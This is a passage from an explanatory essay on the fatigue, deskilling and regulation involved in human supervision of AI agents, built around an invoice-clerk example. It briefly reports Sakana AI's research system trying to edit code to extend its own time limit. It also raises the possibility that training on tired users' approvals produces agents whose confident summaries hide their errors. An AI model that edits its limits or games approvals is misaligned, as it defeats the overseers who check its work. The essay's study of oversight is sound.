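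Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then ran a study at a real airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time over about four months, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of the fake threats the airport used to test them. Within the longer sessions, the share caught fell over time only when images came quickly.

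The result supports long watches less than it first appears to, because few screeners watched for the full hour. Their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, and they could stop whenever they felt tired. On average, they said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes, which seems reasonable for people who are also free to stop earlier. They also found that differences between screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time, workload and the other measured factors combined. A manager may therefore gain more by choosing the right supervisor than by timing breaks precisely.

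Pace matters here, as it did in the vigilance experiments. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of false threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The clerk has 3.3 steps a minute to check with one agent, but would have 6.7 with two, which is above the screeners' threshold. She would probably do worse than the screeners at the same pace, since they need only about four seconds to judge most bags and she needs much longer to check a supplier.

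If the agent pauses during her breaks, the airport's pattern of 20 minutes on and ten off would stretch its five-hour run to seven hours and 20 minutes. With 40 minutes on and ten off, the run would take six hours and ten minutes. She can do other work in the breaks, so the firm does not lose all of that time. But a break can at best restore her to her starting level. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so rest alone would not have made them good supervisors.

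An employer could also try to keep a supervisor alert for longer. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods ranging from background music to weak electrical stimulation of the brain. Music improved detection in some monitoring tasks and costs almost nothing to try. Studies of brain stimulation have conflicting results. Some of the drugs that help people concentrate also cause headaches and insomnia, and it would be unreasonable to ask someone to risk those side effects to check invoices.

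### Seeded errors

Many airports use software that inserts a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message then tells the screener whether she caught or missed the picture, and that she also sees a message if she raises an alarm when the software has inserted nothing. A manager could test a clerk who checks invoices in the same way, by changing the supplier on a few invoices and having a program correct them before any payment is made.

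Feedback is probably the best reason to do this. Without it, the clerk may not learn that she missed an error until a supplier complains weeks later. Al-Shargie and colleagues report that people who receive feedback during a monitoring task perform better, and that the benefit carries over to similar tasks and can continue after the feedback stops. Mackworth's observers also improved when he told them how they were doing.

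Seeded errors also make errors more common, which can make a supervisor readier to object. Telling her that errors are more common than she thinks may not work. In the laboratory study, the researchers told screeners what share of bags contained threats, but the screeners' willingness to report a threat changed only as they experienced that share for themselves.

Raising the prevalence much takes a lot of seeded errors. Adding 20 to the clerk's 1,000 steps raises it from 1% to 2.9%, and reaching 10% would take 100. Higher prevalence also led screeners to raise more false alarms. They caught more threats, but they were no better at telling bags with threats from bags without them.

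The manager can also use seeded errors to measure the clerk's hit rate, but this takes time. Buser found that an airport needs about 100 false threats per screener to get a reasonably reliable figure. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. At 20 seeds per backlog, reaching 100 would take five backlogs.

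The clerk's hit rate on seeded errors is useful only if they resemble the agent's real ones. Buser compared screeners' results on false threats with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and concluded that false threats can be a valid measure. But she also cites a study in which a third of the false images looked unrealistic, so a screener could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. If the manager always seeds misspelt names, the clerk may become very good at finding them and still miss a bill the agent has paid twice.

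Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is not enough evidence of fatigue, because even an alert clerk who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. She would miss two in a row only 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a tired clerk who catches half. Waiting for two misses in a row gives the manager a much better signal, but keeps a tired clerk working longer.

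The program that removes the planted errors must remove every one, or the firm will have introduced an error itself. At the airport in the field study, staff rescreened every bag with a false threat in case it also contained a real one.

### Rotation and second reviewers

With a second clerk, the agent could keep running while the first clerk rests. They could swap every half hour, with one watching and the other doing different work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such shifts for long or high-stakes tasks. They also suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without. But at each change, the clerk who takes over has not seen what the agent has just done, and people tend to be slow on their first step after a switch.

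The benefit of having two people check the same work depends on whether they check it independently. Suppose each catches half of the errors when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 30%, together they will catch 51%, about the same as one person working alone.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews in a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but it did not help them notice events the automation had missed.

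A manager can make it harder for two checkers to rely on each other by hiding the first one's verdict from the second. The manager can also give them different jobs, such as checking suppliers and checking amounts, so that each knows nobody else will catch what they miss. Nothing is then checked twice, so this makes sense only if one careful person is enough for each kind of error.

A reviewer should also not be the person who wants the work finished. Mitchell and colleagues call for firms to separate these roles, since someone who benefits from an approval has a reason to grant it. With the roles separated, the clerk would check an agent clearing a colleague's backlog instead of her own. She would have less reason to hurry but would know less about the suppliers.

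### Handing the work back for a while

Doing the task herself from time to time can also keep a supervisor attentive. Engineers use the term "adaptive automation" for systems that shift work between person and machine as conditions change. As evidence for rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite, among other studies, a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. It used a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments, in which a computer monitored the gauges. Partway through, participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. Afterwards, they caught more of the computer's failures than a group that had never taken back the gauges.

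Some participants got the gauges back only if they had been monitoring poorly, and this also improved detection. The clerk's manager could use the same rule and give her some invoices to process by hand after she misses two seeded errors in a row. This would spare an alert clerk most of the manual work.

If she posted 25 of the 250 invoices by hand while the agent waited, the job would take about six and a half hours instead of five. But she would learn which suppliers have similar names and which invoices are awkward, which she doesn't learn by clicking "approve". A ten-minute interval in a flight simulator is very different from an afternoon of invoices, though, so findings from one may not apply to the other. Timing also matters, because a task that comes back when she is already busy adds to her work when she is least able to handle it.

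### Answering before the agent does

When the clerk posts an invoice by hand, the agent can prepare its own entry without showing it to her, and a program can alert her if the two entries differ. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism because she has to record her entry before she sees the agent's. It is meant to prevent anchoring, in which seeing an answer first biases a person's own judgment toward it.

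With this method, the clerk doesn't need to be suspicious, because the program detects disagreements for her. In the earlier example of lookalike suppliers, the agent was right 85% of the time and the clerk 97%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on fewer than one in 200 of these invoices. But a name that misleads one of them is more likely to mislead the other. She may also give in to the agent when she sees the disagreement, so the comparison guarantees only that she takes a second look.

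Doing this for all 250 invoices would take her a whole working day, so it is much more practical for the few that the agent or a checking program escalates. It also works only when the question has a definite answer. The clerk can name the right supplier in advance, but a programmer can't predict which of a hundred commands an agent will run next.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the supervisor questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval depends on. These questions add little work if they are rare, but if they come up often, people will probably type whatever closes the prompt.

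### Approving plans and irreversible steps

A firm can also ask for the clerk's approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting out in advance what the agent may do without permission, then stopping it before any step with serious consequences. The agent could open files and match purchase orders freely, but it would need the clerk's approval before making a payment. If the firm paid its suppliers in ten batches of 25 invoices, the clerk would have ten approvals to consider instead of 1,000.

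Approving invoices in batches would make each approval cover much more work. At two minutes an invoice, carefully reviewing a batch of 25 would take 50 minutes, and reviewing all ten batches would take as long as checking every invoice separately. But the supervisor would see related entries together. A bill paid twice is easier to spot in a list sorted by supplier than when the two payments come up an hour apart.

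Approving the agent's plan is quicker than approving each action but protects against fewer errors. If the plan is to pay every invoice immediately, including those not due for a month, the clerk can correct 250 mistakes before the agent starts. A plan to match each invoice to its supplier and post the entry is sensible, but the clerk can't see from it when the agent will choose the wrong supplier. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though that does not show that they catch more errors by reviewing plans.

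People also seem to dislike checking everything. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists supervised an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many still checked every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops don't show which approach finds the most mistakes, but a supervisor who finds the work pointless is unlikely to do it well for long.

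### Which proposals have evidence from AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues list proposals for the developers who build agents and the employers who decide how staff use them. They drew most of the list from research on older automation and on AI that gives advice. The table groups their main proposals by where the evidence comes from.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence with AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
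|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks before human review | Developer | In Anthropic's experiment, its check blocked 89% of dangerous commands | Not needed |
| Seeded errors | Both | Anthropic used one to measure testers, not to improve them | Airport screening |
| Approval of plans, batches or serious steps | Developer | Records of what users approve, but no comparison of errors caught | Workshops on AI grading |
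| Own answer before the AI's | Developer | No known test | Experiments with AI advice |
| Breaks and shifts | Employer | No known test | Vigilance experiments and airport screening |
| Rotation between manual and automated work | Employer | No known test | Flight simulation |
| Tracking review times and how often people overrule the machine | Both | No known test | Medical alerts and experiments with AI advice |
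| Tracking whether people ask for evidence | Both | No known test | New proposal |
| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as its user tires | Both | No known test | New proposal |

The last proposal is to train AI systems only on approvals that a later audit has confirmed, which could reduce a risk that ordinary fatigue research doesn't cover. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired clerk approves whatever comes with a confident summary, and a developer treats her approvals as signs of good work, training may unintentionally produce an agent that writes more confident summaries, making its errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but have not measured it.

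Tracking the clerk's behaviour is easy because the software already records when she opens and answers each prompt. If her reviews get shorter while she keeps approving the same share of prompts, she may have stopped reading, or she may have become more skilled, like the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial who sped up without missing more cancers. To find out which, the manager has to seed errors or run an audit.

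Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the records to judge staff. People also change their behaviour to suit a measure. If the manager rewards long review times, the clerk can open a prompt and leave the desk.

### When people resist the friction

Most of these remedies slow people down on purpose, and people often object. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. One made them decide before they saw the advice, and another made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

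A developer who relies on customer satisfaction to choose features will therefore tend to remove the ones that help most. Users can also turn off or get around these features themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all prompts switched off, and Tesla drivers apparently learned to do just enough to silence their car's reminders.

Forbidding staff to switch off a safeguard will not make them read what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that penalize careful checking, which removes one reason to rush. How much a safeguard slows the work probably matters more. A compulsory 30-second wait before each of the clerk's 1,000 approvals would add more than eight hours to the job, and she would spend most of that time looking at something else. The same wait before each of ten payment batches would add five minutes.

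## How jobs and skills change when the tedious work is delegated

When the agent posts the 250 invoices, the clerk still sets the goal, judges the exceptions the agent can't settle, checks the results, and answers for them when a supplier rings about a missing payment. Setting the goal includes deciding whether an invoice that is £2 above its purchase order counts as a match. Catalini and colleagues call this arrangement a "sandwich" because people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people verify the outcome and take responsibility for it.

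Whether her job becomes less tedious depends mostly on how much she has to check. Posting 250 invoices by hand takes her 21 hours, while checking them all at two minutes each takes more than eight. The work is shorter but duller, because she only compares names and amounts. If she has to judge only 50 exceptions, she needs an hour and 40 minutes. Her firm also decides how the time she saves is used. If it gives her two and a half times as many invoices to check, she will spend the same 21 hours as before, but only on checking.

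### Too much and too little to do on the same day

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth describes two opposite problems for people who supervise AI. One is the verification burden, where a person has more output to evaluate than she can handle. The other is what he calls vigilance atrophy, where she has so little to do that she stops paying attention. He points out that both can affect the same person on the same day.

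Suppose the agent flags 55 invoices during its five-hour run, and 50 of them arrive in the first hour because it starts with the newest suppliers. The clerk then receives 100 minutes of checking work in 60 minutes. Once she has caught up, she has about ten minutes of work in the remaining three hours and 20 minutes. On average she is busy for 22 minutes an hour, which would look comfortable in a report to her manager.

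The obvious remedies for overload and underload conflict. Hallsworth suggests reducing overload by limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and keeping some time free of supervision. His remedy for underload is to have people practise the work the AI has taken over, which gives them more to do. With invoices, the manager can reduce both problems by queuing the flagged ones for the clerk to work through at her own pace, but he can't do this with steps that the agent needs approved immediately.

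Hallsworth also worries about people whose work loses its meaning. A radiologist who supervises a machine that reads scans has given up the judgement that made her a radiologist, and he suggests that she might start objecting to the machine's answers out of boredom or ill will. She would then raise more false alarms even though her eyesight and knowledge hadn't changed. This is speculation, and it probably applies less to the clerk, because few people build their identity around typing in amounts.

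### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies about the strain of working with AI. The researchers, from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it.

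That figure is hard to interpret because the survey question specified the cause of the fatigue. Respondents who said yes had to decide both that AI had tired them and that they had used too much of it. A similar share might have said yes if the question had been about email.

In one survey, workers whose AI use needed a lot of supervision reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose AI use needed little. But people who supervise a lot of AI may also have more demanding jobs, so the survey can't show that supervision caused the difference. Big Medium, a design company, wrongly says on its website that supervision "caused" the extra effort.

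Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose when they used a second AI tool, rose by less with a third, and fell after that. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools, whereas the researchers wrote only that the scores "dipped". Rogelberg also reports that 34% of workers with brain fry actively intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of other workers. In a firm with 1,000 AI users, 140 would have brain fry at the survey's rate, and about 48 of them would intend to leave, compared with 35 if they left at the same rate as other workers intended to. Even if brain fry caused the entire difference, it would add about 13 people intending to leave per 1,000 AI users.

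Delegating tedious work seems to help in a different way. Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't. Burnout here means emotional exhaustion from long-term stress at work. These workers also felt more engaged and more connected to colleagues, but Big Medium reports that using AI for unpleasant tasks still left people mentally tired. Axios says, more loosely, that delegating these tasks can reduce brain fry itself. If Big Medium is right, the clerk could like her job more after delegating the invoices and still be just as tired.

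All these results are self-reported by workers. BCG also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on adopting AI and its researchers recommend redesigning jobs and training staff, which is the kind of work it sells. The findings may still be right, but these are reasons to wait for a study that measures errors or working hours before basing policy on them.

### A company where people took on more work

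From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes employees who worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day. Product managers and designers started writing code. People sent prompts to AI during lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that it could work while they were away. Many ran several agents at once and kept switching between them to check the results.

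Some of the extra work fell on other people. Engineers spent more time correcting code that colleagues had produced with AI, often in response to informal requests that no manager had planned for. Similarly, if the sales team started using an agent to create purchase orders, the clerk might have to fix the mistakes even though nobody had asked her to supervise the agent.

The study is good evidence that AI can intensify work, but not that it usually does. It covers one company, has no comparison group, and was still in progress when it was reported. Staff chose to do more, partly because they enjoyed it, and a clerk with a fixed backlog may have less room to expand her job. Rogelberg reports that the extra workload led to burnout and lower efficiency in the long run, but the original article mostly presents these as risks, and the study's eight months are too short to establish a long-run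 effect.

### Do people lose the skill they delegate?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. She looks for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. One measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI can help by drawing a box around each suspicious spot on the screen.

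In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

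The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection.

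Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas didn't change, but they were so rare that the data could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

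Fatigue is a more serious alternative explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those with AI. The doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A separate experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box to appear might keep waiting when there is no AI.

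van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may spend less attention on spotting growths and more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, so they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

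A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
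| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the results for experienced doctors don't rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

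Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI mainly changes how doctors look at the screen, the effect could wear off once they stop using it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the team behind a three-year Japanese study, also reports that detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

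So far, the colonoscopy evidence fits a temporary change of habit at least as well as a loss of skill. Aviation gives more reason to expect skill loss over longer periods. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Other simulator research found that pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the ability a supervisor needs, which is to work out what is happening and what to do next.

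### Who will supervise the agents in ten years?

Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates junior jobs also stops training the people who could later check the automation. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has ten senior accountants. One retires each year, and the firm hires one trainee a year, who takes five years to qualify. If an AI agent does the trainees' work and the firm hires nobody for three years, it saves three trainees' salaries. For the first five years it still has ten senior accountants, because earlier trainees keep qualifying. By the end of the eighth year it has seven, and any extra trainees it hires will take five years to qualify. It could hire from competitors, unless they had also stopped hiring trainees.

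The argument makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that firms will hire fewer beginners. Staff at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied took on work that might previously have justified hiring someone, so junior jobs could disappear without anyone being dismissed. But the researchers did not count the jobs affected. Margondai and colleagues report that the wider shift of human work towards specifying tasks and verifying results was barely visible in labour-market data by mid-2026. That is weak evidence about beginners in particular, since firms could hire fewer of them while total employment hardly changed.

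The evidence is mixed on the second part, that beginners can't learn to check work without first doing the routine version. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had AI, and afterwards showed no sign of having learned less. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that those who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But in both cases the beginners still did the examination themselves, whereas a trainee who watches an agent post invoices gets much less practice.

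Trainees could instead practise on cases chosen to teach them. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some specific skills. A trainee accountant could work through 100 old invoices, half of them with known errors, in a few hours and see more mistakes than she would in months of ordinary posting. Catalini and colleagues see such synthetic practice as a way to reach expertise faster. Firms won't automatically provide it, because they pay for the training now and may later lose the trainee to a competitor.

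### Keeping enough skill in reserve

Even a firm that understands all this may let its staff's checking ability decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show why with a model in which people and an automated check review the same work. They assume that each contributes independent evidence, so the squares of their sensitivities add up:

d′² (together) = d′² (person) + d′² (automated check)

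At a 5% false alarm rate, the alert clerk, whose d′ is 2.5, catches 80% of errors alone. She and an equally good automated check would together catch 97%. A check with a d′ of 4 would catch 99.1% without her and 99.9% with her. Her skill adds 17 percentage points in the first case and less than one in the second, so the firm gains less from paying for her practice as the check improves.

Gan and Gan then simulated firms that choose how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that skills fade and the automated check sometimes fails. The table shows the share of errors the firms catch at a 5% false alarm rate. The model's periods have no fixed length.

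| Quality of the automated check | Routine work kept for practice | Check working | Check just failed | Five periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% |

The firm with the best check gives its staff no routine practice and is almost helpless when the check fails. The simulated firms choose this policy even though they bear the full cost of every error, because failures are rare enough that it minimises their total cost. The percentages depend on invented settings, and the assumption that people and the check provide independent evidence is generous, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same commands as its automated check. If people and the check tend to miss the same errors, human skill is worth less while the check works than the model implies.

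A promise to retrain people after a failure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose staff lose 10% of their checking ability each month without practice, and retraining takes four months to have any effect. To still have enough ability in the fourth month, after three months of loss, they must start with about 1.37 times what they need (1/0.9³).

Some regulators therefore require practice whether or not it is worthwhile. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Such a policy works only if someone measures the practice. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but an official audit three years later found that the regulator was poorly equipped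 to determine how often they did.

Gan and Gan propose testing people on seeded errors with the automated check switched off. A test with 100 wrong items and 100 correct ones would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish the alert clerk from one whose d′ has fallen to 1.6, but not to detect a small decline from one month to the next.

Not every firm needs this reserve. If the check on the invoices breaks down, the clerk's manager can usually delay the payments until someone repairs it, but a hospital can't wait with a patient on the operating table. Firms can also accept more false alarms for a while. In the simulation, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises the worst-prepared firm's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%, though someone then has to investigate the extra objections.

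### Building more valuable skills

Losing a skill doesn't always leave a person worse off. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving, though many people had worried that calculators would ruin arithmetic. They add that generative AI may be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the calculation, but there is still little evidence for this.

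If the clerk no longer has to post invoices, she could learn to forecast the firm's cash or negotiate better terms with suppliers, both of which probably pay more than data entry. The product managers who started writing code also took on new kinds of work. Whether the clerk gets the chance depends on her employer, who may prefer to have her supervise three more agents.

The new skills may also not help her supervise the agent. Knowing which suppliers offer discounts won't help her notice that the agent has chosen a name with one wrong letter. She could become more valuable to the firm each year while getting worse at checking the agent's work. If the firm still relies on her to catch the agent's errors, it also has to pay for her to practice catching them.

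## Arguments over requiring a human supervisor

A firm may also keep a supervisor because the law requires one, even if her checks cost it more than they save. Such a law can make sense, because firms tend to ignore losses that fall on other people. But it can also require a firm to give someone a job that hardly anybody does well.

### What Article 14 asks for

The best-known requirement, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). These include many systems for employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that posts supplier invoices almost certainly would not.

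The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. The design must also enable her "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since training about automation bias did not help the two-person crews notice what the automation had missed.

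The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. Police, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow the two-person rule where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a wrong match can do some of its worst damage in these fields.

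Article 14 doesn't limit how long a person may keep watch or how many cases or systems one person may oversee, and it doesn't require breaks. EU airport rules, by contrast, limit how long screeners normally watch without a break. A lawyer could argue that nobody "effectively" oversees a system in the fifth hour of a watch, but the text doesn't settle this. It also doesn't require anyone to watch continuously.

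How regulators test compliance will therefore matter a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), a position paper, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. If the clerk's agent were a high-risk system, an inspector with a checklist would confirm that she has a stop button and has read the manual, while an experimenter would plant errors in the fourth hour and count how many she caught.

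These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the stand-alone systems had been due to comply by August 2026. The law that changed these dates also allows the Commission to relax Article 14 for some products if other safety rules protect people equally well. It also clarifies that firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

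### Keeping a person on watch throughout

One argument for continuous supervision is that some harm is irreversible. A reviewer who discovers a deleted archive the next morning can't bring it back. Another is that testing can't reveal every way an agent might fail. Passi and Singh argue that human oversight will always be necessary because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. They cite a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

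Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, writes that nobody can program an automated system for every possible event, and that most accidents involve combinations nobody anticipated. She adds that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society for what it does.

These are good reasons to want a capable supervisor, but they don't show that someone who watches for hours will be capable. Most of the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. Passi and Singh themselves say that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

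Most of the argument for requiring a supervisor also supports measures short of continuous watching. To prevent irreversible harm, a firm can require approval just before the few steps that can't be undone. To make someone answerable, it can name the manager who decided to use the agent, even if that manager never watches it. Unforeseen failures are harder to deal with this way because nobody can list them in advance, and a person watching may notice something odd that no automated check was built to find. But these failures are rare, and people are particularly bad at noticing rare events during a long watch.

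### Leaving most steps to automated checks

A firm could instead have software review every step and have people review only the serious ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check did far better than the testers and didn't get worse during a session. A person who approves only ten payment batches also has a realistic chance of reading each one.

Deciding in advance which steps are serious is difficult. Suppose an agent copies a list of suppliers' bank details into a shared folder and later gives a contractor access to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the list. With several agents, one might copy the list and another grant the access, so checking one agent at a time could miss the leak.

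In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that arise between agents. One of their concerns is that the demand for supervision can outgrow people's capacity to intervene. They also note that programs can quickly verify much of what a coding agent produces, but judging legal work takes a qualified lawyer. Automated checks are therefore likely to be weakest in some of the work where mistakes are hardest to see.

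Even so, the evidence for this arrangement is strongest for long runs of routine, reversible steps. The case for it is much weaker for work where nobody can say what a dangerous step looks like.

### Fitting the job to human attention

Others would keep the human supervisor but change the job, for instance with shorter stretches of monitoring, deliberately planted errors and work she can do at her own pace. Their best argument is that attention fails under particular conditions, most of which an employer chooses. If the clerk misses errors because the agent sets the pace and she sees a thousand nearly identical prompts, her misses are poor evidence of what she could do in a better-designed job.

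Passi and Singh want supervisors to have usable records, time and authority. They would make the companies that build agents responsible for the records, and employers responsible for the time and authority. Supervisors need the records because a pause button is little use if they can't tell what the agent has done.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar case about public officials. In his research, people came to rely more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that helped them deliberate. When that AI later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated use of a system. Testing staff only in their first week may overstate their ability to do so later.

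The main objection to redesign is that it slows the work. Nobody has tested most of the proposals with AI agents, either. Spatola himself points out that tight deadlines and productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept the machine's output, and a better screen does not remove those pressures. Even after a redesign, there is a limit to how much one person can check. At two minutes per invoice, the clerk can check 240 in an eight-hour day, while four agents running at the present speed would post 1,600.

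### Green's argument for institutional oversight

Green (2021) questions the requirement itself in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use in decisions and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, which creates a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility.

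He also doubts that better training or design will be enough. The Ford School (2025), where he teaches, quotes his comments in the Financial Times about overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review.

Green would place the duty on institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval. Suppose a benefits office wants software to flag fraudulent claims, and a trial shows that caseworkers catch only 15% of the claims it wrongly flags. The office could no longer offer the caseworkers as its main safeguard, so it would have to either show that the software is acceptable without them or not use it.

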